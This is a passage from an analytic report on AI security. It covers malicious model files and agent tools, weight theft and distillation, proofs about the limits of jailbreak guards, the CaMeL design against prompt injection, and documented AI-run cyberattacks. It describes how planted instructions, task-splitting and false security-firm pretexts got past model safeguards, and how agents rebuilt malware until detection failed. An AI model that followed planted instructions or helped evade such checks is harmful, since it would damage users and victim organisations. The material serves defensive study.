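A downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways. Its weights may contain a backdoor, which an attacker can plant by poisoning the training data or by altering the weights directly. The file may also contain ordinary malicious code. Python programmers have long stored models in a format called pickle, which can contain code that runs as soon as the file is opened. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two such malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public model library. Both files were deliberately broken so that the malicious code ran before the error appeared, and the library's scanner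 had not flagged them. Newer formats that store only numbers prevent this attack, but they don't prevent backdoors in the weights.

Malicious software packages are a more familiar route of attack. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package that passes requests to many AI providers. The added code collected passwords and access keys. Such packages are good targets because they typically run on machines that hold the keys to several AI services.

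Coding models have also given attackers a new route into the software supply chain by recommending packages that don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 pieces of code written by 16 models and found that nearly 20% of the packages the models recommended were fictitious. Many of the invented names came up repeatedly. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names and wait for someone to install it on a model's recommendation.

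Agent tools are harder to vet because the attacker can write the harmful part in plain English, which a scanner that looks for malicious code might not flag. In July 2025, someone got an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon withdrew the release and said that the instruction had not harmed any customer's resources.

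In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a tool that let agents send email. Its first 15 versions worked as advertised. The next version added a line that secretly copied every email to the tool's developer. A company that had carefully checked one of the earlier versions before installing it would have found nothing wrong, and would then have received the malicious code in a routine update. A digital signature would not have helped, because it shows who published a file but not whether the publisher is honest.

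### Theft of weights and copying through answers

A thief who has copied a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little further training. The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses the model, cut off access or install an update.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the data centre's software. It also defines five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out, from amateurs at the lowest level to the most capable states at the highest.

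The large size of the weights file helps defenders. Copying two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the same copy takes 23 days, and someone may well notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, though they do little to stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

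The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023, without a break-in. Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Espionage has also targeted the technology used to train models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with companies in China, Ding had copied files about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers.

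Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. They send it a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling someone else's model usually breaks the terms of service. Unlike the model extraction described earlier, distillation doesn't recover the original weights. The copy learns to imitate the answers it has seen and may do poorly on other kinds of questions. It also may not refuse requests that the original would refuse.

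In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A busy customer could produce that many, so a limit on each account would have achieved little. The accusation rests on Anthropic's own analysis of its traffic. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

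### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

Defences against jailbreaks and injection keep failing, and in June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that a perfect defence is impossible. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, published the proof in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). It adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev uses a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin that concerns the length of computer programs.

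The argument, as Vassilev gives it in the preprint, goes roughly like this:

1. The system accepts prompts of any length, and its policy forbids infinitely many of them. If there were a longest forbidden prompt, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer one.
2. The safeguards work as a *checker*. It receives a statement and a proposed proof, and it accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.
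3. Choose a number n and consider, for a forbidden prompt x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
4. Now write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs in order. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and outputs that x. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits.
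5. Suppose that n is a million and the fixed code takes 50,000 bits. Writing down n takes 20 bits, so the program has 50,020. If it ever stopped, it would output a prompt that, according to an accepted proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, although infinitely many of the statements are true.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. NIST put it more strongly in its announcement, saying that whatever rules a system has, some prompt will get it to ignore them.

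The conclusion doesn't follow from the five steps. The checker cannot prove how long a program must be to output a certain prompt, but a filter can work without that proof. For example, a shop assistant that accepts only an eight-digit order number blocks every forbidden prompt, even though there are infinitely many and no checker can prove how complex the longest of them are.

Step 4 has another problem. A program that goes through the forbidden prompts in order needs a way to tell which prompts are forbidden, and any procedure that can do this is already a perfect filter.

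Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, whose *context window* limits the length of a prompt. This version is an even weaker claim about what is possible, because a finite set of prompts has, in principle, a complete list of the forbidden ones. In practice, nobody could write the list or test every entry, and Vassilev notes that there are not enough resources on Earth to do so.

His informal argument is stronger than the theorem. A request to explain how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and the wording alone may not show which. Attackers can exploit this ambiguity in many ways, such as role play, poetry or a conversation that escalates gradually. Together with the test results above, this is good reason to expect that a determined attacker can jailbreak any general-purpose chatbot of the current kind, but it doesn't prove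 that a better design is impossible.

Vassilev's practical advice holds regardless. He recommends constantly searching for new adversarial prompts, continuously updating the safeguards, and designing systems to limit the damage and recover quickly after a successful attack. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than the attacker has. He also points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works.

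### Related results and systems restricted by design

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work and repairs part of it. Hasan requires a single proof to establish both that a case complies with the policy and that it is complex, so no one needs a list of cases in advance. Hasan shows that no such proof exists beyond some level of complexity, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case. But a verifier only has to prove compliance. If the policy is that a car must stay below 50 km/h, checking the speed is enough, however complicated the scene around the car is.

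Two papers from November 2026 draw the boundary more convincingly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a guard that checks a model's outputs, and assumes that the model can produce any finite text. A guard that blocks everything the policy forbids and passes everything it permits then exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text violates it.

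If such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it. Conversely, a perfect guard provides such an algorithm. Given any text, the algorithm searches for a prompt that makes the model produce it, then applies the guard. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could make it perfect by correcting them with a list. Every guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many mistakes.

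An algorithm can check any text for banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether running it would do something harmful, if programs can be of any length and run for any time. A policy that bans such programs is therefore undecidable. Blocking every output is always safe but useless, and any guard that lets nothing forbidden through under an undecidable policy must also block infinitely many permitted texts. Amer and colleagues stress that this result does not show how often a guard errs in ordinary use.

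In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that decides whether an agent's code may run. A program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and do something forbidden only if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, is true. Running it for a while without a violation doesn't prove it safe, since the violation might come at the next step.

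Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that only 1.6% ever did the forbidden thing, and a test run of 128 steps caught all of those. When he wrote a program to defeat each of eight gatekeepers, seven of the gatekeepers failed. The eighth simulated the program for its full permitted running time, which is correct but slow. The 1.6% shouldn't be read as a forecast, because random programs don't represent what real agents write. The useful finding is the difference between random and hostile programs, which matches the hijacking tests.

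Neither paper rules out strong guarantees for more limited systems. A gatekeeper can admit only programs of a simple form known to be safe, though it will reject some harmless programs too. In exhaustive tests on very small models of programs, the simplest such rule admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A *monitor* can also watch a program while it runs and stop it before a forbidden action. Amer and colleagues show that this enforces a ban on specified actions exactly, provided that the monitor sees every action and can stop each one. They therefore favour controlling what an agent does over judging the text of the request.

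The same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it, so a list of forbidden actions isn't enough to stop prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads emails and web pages but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against fixed rules. A planted instruction to forward the customer list would have no effect, because the model that reads it cannot add steps to the plan.

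In the AgentDojo tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone has to write the rules, and the design is poorly suited to tasks where the agent must decide what to do next based on what it reads. The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, not the accuracy of its reports. If a planted text says that an invoice has already been paid, the agent may still tell its owner so.

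## Attacks carried out with AI

AI can now do much of the dull work of breaking into a company's network, which includes scanning thousands of internet addresses, trying passwords, reading the manuals of unfamiliar software and sorting stolen files. AI-enabled attacks range from a fraudulent email with no mistakes to a campaign in which a spy service uses AI agents to probe fifty networks overnight.

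### Assistance, automation and agent-run campaigns

*Assistance* means that a person carries out the attack with help from a model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller apparently could not write the difficult parts without Claude, Anthropic's model, and offered finished packages for $400 to $1,200.

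With *automation*, a program that uses a model carries out particular steps, such as sorting stolen documents, and a person decides what to do with the results. In an *agent-run campaign*, a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out most of the steps, often against many targets at once.

The software used in attack campaigns run by AI agents often began as a free tool for *penetration testing*, in which specialists break into a system with its owner's permission. The US agency CISA calls such tools "agentic offensive frameworks" when attackers use them. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) lists the five frameworks CISA has named, including ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI.

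Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated part of the attack itself. But a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more AI autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, which makes them weak evidence about typical misuse.

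A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out more for how they coordinated the AI's work than for their technical skill. The sample includes only users Anthropic caught.

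### What AI does at each stage of an intrusion

*Reconnaissance* means gathering information about a target. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes attackers who used models to draw up organisation charts of large companies' finance and security departments, which helps in choosing whom to deceive. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. The scanner was ordinary software, so AI presumably helped most with building and running the system around it.

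*Deception* is the stage with the best experimental evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent fake emails to 101 participants. About 54% of those who received emails researched and written entirely by an AI system clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. The groups were small, but even a somewhat lower click rate would matter, because the AI emails took almost no labour.

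Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that had automated nearly all of its phishing process. Its AI workflows registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator mostly adjusted the instructions.

The next stage is finding flaws. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step of a popular administration tool, but still required a valid password. It relied on a logic error, in which the programmer had written an exception that contradicted the login rule. Older automated scanners mostly look for crashes and known dangerous patterns, whereas models are fairly good at spotting contradictions like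 this one because they can work out what the code is supposed to do.

Google had no record of the criminals' prompts and inferred AI's role from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. According to CyberScoop, Google was confident that the model was neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Mythos. The criminals had planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, and Google may have prevented this by alerting the tool's maker.

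When a software maker publishes a fix, it shows attackers where the flaw was, and they often try to exploit the flaw before users install the fix. AI shortens the time users have to do so, but it also produces many exploits that don't work. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on October 21. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written many.

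Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with attackers using AI to find flaws, but the count does not show how many of the 22 involved AI, and a single month can be unusual.

Once inside, attackers *move through the network* towards accounts with more access. One criminal group in Anthropic's 2026 report went from one key stolen from a developer to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers also need to stay hidden. The Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Google found a cruder attempt at evasion in malware padded with harmless code, apparently written by AI, that checked the computer's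 daylight-saving setting 32 times.

Finally, attackers *take data*. After breaking into a software provider, another affiliate of the same criminal group extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then used AI agents to do nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Attackers now also use models to read stolen data and work out what it is worth, which a person used to have to do.

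### The two 2025 cases and the sceptics

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in a month and extort them. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the victims included health care, emergency services, government and religious institutions, and that ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. According to Anthropic, Claude helped choose which data to take and analysed victims' finances to set the demands. Anthropic based its account on the hacker's use of its service and did not publicly name the person.

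Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the campaign had about 30 targets and that AI automated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Qasim (2025) notes in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers breached only a small number of the targets.

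Security researchers quickly objected. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, Goodin (2025) quoted Dan Tentler, a security specialist who doubted that attackers could get models to do so much when everyone else got refusals and invented answers. Others complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the server addresses and file fingerprints that let defenders check their networks for the same intruder. Anthropic reported that Claude had invented findings, including passwords that did not work, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

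The sceptics had a point about the percentage, because an agent that sends thousands of requests will do most of the "work" by almost any count, even if a person makes every important decision. Anthropic could see the prompts, so it had good evidence of how the attackers used Claude. It had less information about what happened on the victims' networks, and it did not publish enough for outsiders to check its claim about China.

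But the events of 2026 have mostly settled the broader question of whether agents can carry out most of an intrusion. Several organisations have since described such attacks without relying on Anthropic's data. Anthropic's 2026 report also includes indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had separately described how the Russian group used hotel Wi-Fi to reach its victims. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who accused Anthropic of making claims that nobody could verify. That accusation is too sweeping for the 2026 cases, though outsiders still cannot inspect the account records behind them.

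### From productivity gains to automated campaigns

Google's reports show how quickly attackers' use of AI changed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, described malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In February 2026, the group still wrote mainly of productivity gains, and ITdaily's *Google* summarised the findings as better versions of existing attacks rather than new ones. The AI-developed zero-day followed in May. ITPro then reported on a Google case in which a criminal used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours.

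On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what it believed was the first cyberattack run by AI from start to finish. The system, which Google named "exploit_agent", compared versions of widely used software from before and after a fix to find the flaw, then wrote and ran an exploit. Otto reports that data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

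Google described the attackers as Russian-speaking because the code contained Russian comments, but it did not name a group or a state. Its restraint was sensible, since comments show at most what language a programmer used, and programmers often copy code.

Google's claim that no human took part at any stage seems to conflict with the FBI's warning of December 5, 2026. The Hacker News reports that in the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs. Much of the conflict may depend on which step is counted as the start of the attack. The Russian comments include an instruction on where to enter access keys, so a person evidently set the system up. Google's claim probably covers only the steps from a published fix to a break-in.

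In a campaign that began on September 25, 2026, a hacker's AI agents tried to enter more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). Researchers told Reuters that the hacker had spent about $5,000 on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or roughly $50 per breach. That figure excludes the hacker's time and the work of whoever wrote the software.

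### State groups and a free hacking tool

ARTEX is the framework that officials mention most. Its developers released it as free software in July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A search of web data from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

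Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) links ARTEX to an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software that IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations and took over ConnectWise's application identities, which already had access to customers' systems. In several cases they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, most of the attempts failed. Microsoft runs the cloud service that the attackers were signing in to, so its account of the sign-ins deserves considerable trust,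 but the link to the Chinese state is harder for others to check.

The security company CrowdStrike attributed another ARTEX campaign, in October, to a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking team, probably in Changsha, China, that targeted about fifty organisations. It does not look like a conventional intelligence operation, since Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The team's AI agents studied network and security products around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. In its own lab, the team confirmed several flaws in a major security product.

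Anthropic attributed the Russian espionage operation on the basis of a Russian-speaking operator, the group's methods and its targets, which were concentrated in Ukraine and Europe. It said its findings were consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

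### Smaller attackers and stolen AI accounts

With AI, one person can now attempt attacks that used to take a team. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined it with data from older leaks and built a service where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

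The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on *API keys* that other customers had accidentally exposed. An API key is a password that lets a program use a model. When an attacker uses a stolen key, its owner pays the bill and the traffic appears to come from the owner. These advantages have made AI companies attractive targets themselves. A Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to obtain such keys from an AI vendor's test system, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal said the goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

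In October 2026, attackers broke into accounts at the AI coding platform OpenCode. The attack affected about 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700.

### What governments have observed

Government agencies have confirmed the trend but said little about its size. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, but hasn't given a count or separated attempts from break-ins. The FBI named no victims in its December warning.

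The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the Swiss cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. Three targeted critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. Nobody knows who was responsible. The success rate is probably high because victims reported the attacks voluntarily, and organisations are more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt.

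Italy's incident response team observed AI agents breaking into a large number of systems within hours. India's national response team warned of AI-assisted attacks that abused companies' normal business processes to trigger payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers a campaign analysed by the security company TrendAI.

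The UK's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) cautions against treating these attacks as entirely new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency found no novel weaknesses among those exploited, and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The differences were speed, persistence and low cost. CISA's assessment is similar. Both agencies were describing frameworks in current use, so their findings don't rule out other groups using AI to find new flaws.

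### Mythos and the discovery of software flaws

The strongest models can do more than most of these attacks have required. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The company gave access to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The AI Track's *Google Stops AI-Assisted Zero-Day Exploit Before Mass Attack* reports that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers.

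*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes some of the flaws the model found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run millions of times. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The total in the thousands therefore rests partly on the assumption that the unreviewed reports were about as good. Outsiders could check few of the flaws, because the software's makers had fixed less than 1% of them and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest.

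An attacker who finds a flaw must still write an exploit for it, and the larger improvement was in this second step. Anthropic gave its models known flaws in the browser Firefox and had them try several hundred times to turn these into working exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. The test left out Firefox's *sandbox*, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser, so none of these exploits alone would have taken over a user's computer.

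Some of Mythos Preview's discoveries of software flaws may have been less exceptional than they looked. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE showed some of the relevant code to eight much smaller models, and all of them recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had presented as a highlight. But AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in a very large program. AISLE also sells its own AI system for finding flaws, so it had a reason to present the system around a model as more important than the model.

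In the misuse cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers used its weaker models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos. The documented attacks are so far a poor guide to what attackers could do with the most capable models.

### Test ranges and defended networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability in two main ways. In a *capture-the-flag* task, a model has to find hidden text by exploiting a flaw. In a *cyber range*, it has to attack a simulated network of many computers, which requires it to carry out a long series of steps and remember what it has already tried.

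*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports the institute's results from April. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. The institute also tested it on a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, which simulated an industrial control system. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores do not show the current limit.

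The ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, a security team may notice an agent partway through an attack, cut off its account and change the passwords it has stolen. The institute therefore declined to conclude that Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. However, the results suggest that a model of this kind could attack a small, weakly protected network by itself once it had access.

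Attacks on real networks succeed less often than the range results might suggest. The September campaign breached about 8% of the websites it tried, Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than 5% of its targets, and the hacktivist got into a third. These rates aren't comparable, because one target may have received a quick automated scan and another a week of attention. They are also weak evidence of how well protected the targets were. An 8% success rate is still a serious problem when a thousand more attempts cost a few thousand dollars. Google's analysts noted that automated tools tend to leave many traces, which should help organisations that monitor their networks.

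### How far open-weight models trail

Anthropic can ban an account or keep a model such as Mythos Preview from the public. Neither measure works on an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Restricting access can therefore help only until open-weight models catch up.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated this gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). By that estimate, open-weight models would match the best closed models of April 2026 in October or November. The estimate describes a general trend, and a particular skill may take longer to appear in open-weight models. Running a very large model also requires expensive hardware or a company that rents it out without vetting its customers.

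Attackers have already begun to combine frontier and open models. The September campaign used DeepSeek's models alongside Claude Code, and exploit_agent combined frontier models with others running on local machines. The NCSC partly attributes the low cost of recent attacks to "cheap, capable open models". In early December 2026 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

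### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI has also started to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Most encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy to set but hard to solve. RSA, for instance, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, 2026) explains that one bypasses older protections on digital signatures, while the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. NIST has disallowed keys of this length for new signatures since 2014, so the main risk is to old equipment that nobody has updated.

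A large enough quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length. NIST has therefore standardised replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given location is very hard. The standards use grids with extra structure, which makes keys smaller but might give attackers something to exploit.

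On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography based on results from an internal Claude model, with computer-checked proofs. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,024, typical examples are:

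| Type of growth | Example | Steps for n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n³ | about 10⁹ |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log₂ n) | about 10³⁰ |
| Exponential | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰⁸ |

An algorithm of this type can be a major theoretical advance and still be far too slow to use. It also needs a large quantum computer. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) concludes that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The review group expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards. Staying with RSA would leave them exposed to a quantum attack known since the 1990s.

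NIST responded on December 3 in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), saying that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

The same week, US officials urged organisations to switch faster because of other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NCSC confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Because the discoveries are unpublished, outside cryptographers cannot check them as they can Anthropic's proofs, and must rely on what the governments say.

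## Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

In military studies, the *offence-defence balance* is how much attackers have to invest to win compared with defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the idea to organisations that lag behind in computer security. Governments have a reason to keep the strongest models scarce if AI mainly helps attackers, and to spread them quickly if it mainly helps defenders. Many official texts assume one or the other. The evidence so far suggests that AI helps organisations that can repair their systems quickly and hurts the slower majority.

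The usual argument that AI favours attackers has four premises: AI finds flaws faster, exploits appear sooner after a flaw becomes public, defenders are slow to install *patches* (updates that fix a flaw), and an attacker needs only one way in.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The Record reported that Google attributed the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days.

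However, exploitation has grown much more slowly than discovery. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a study for the security company VulnCheck, found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of known exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI's help (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concludes that AI discovery has been overhyped, and that access to stronger models currently helps defenders more than attackers.

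This is the best evidence against the view that AI favours attackers, but it has gaps. The 1,061 flaws come from public records of AI discoveries, so they leave out any flaw that a spy service found with AI and kept secret. Attackers often exploit a flaw months after its publication, so the count of 14 exploited flaws will probably grow. The data also end in June, before the release of ARTEX and the agent-run campaigns of the autumn.

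Attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities sooner, according to figures from Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the mean time to exploit as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began before a patch was available. It is hard to attribute this 70-day fall to AI, because 64 days of it had occurred by 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

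A mean can also mislead. If attackers exploit one flaw 5 days after its patch, another 10 days after and a third 60 days before, the mean is −15 days, although defenders had a chance to patch two of the three in time. VulnCheck instead uses the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation. That median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, in line with the two previous years.

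Cases from the second half of 2026 are more alarming. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes an operator who directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program on August 31. Using a cheap open-weight model, the agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The campaign eventually compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools.

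Even keeping a flaw secret until it is patched may offer less protection than it used to. Maintainers of open-source software often tell only a few trusted people about a flaw before the patch is ready. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what such a flaw concerned, but whose agents found it before the patch was public.

### Slow patching and the single way in

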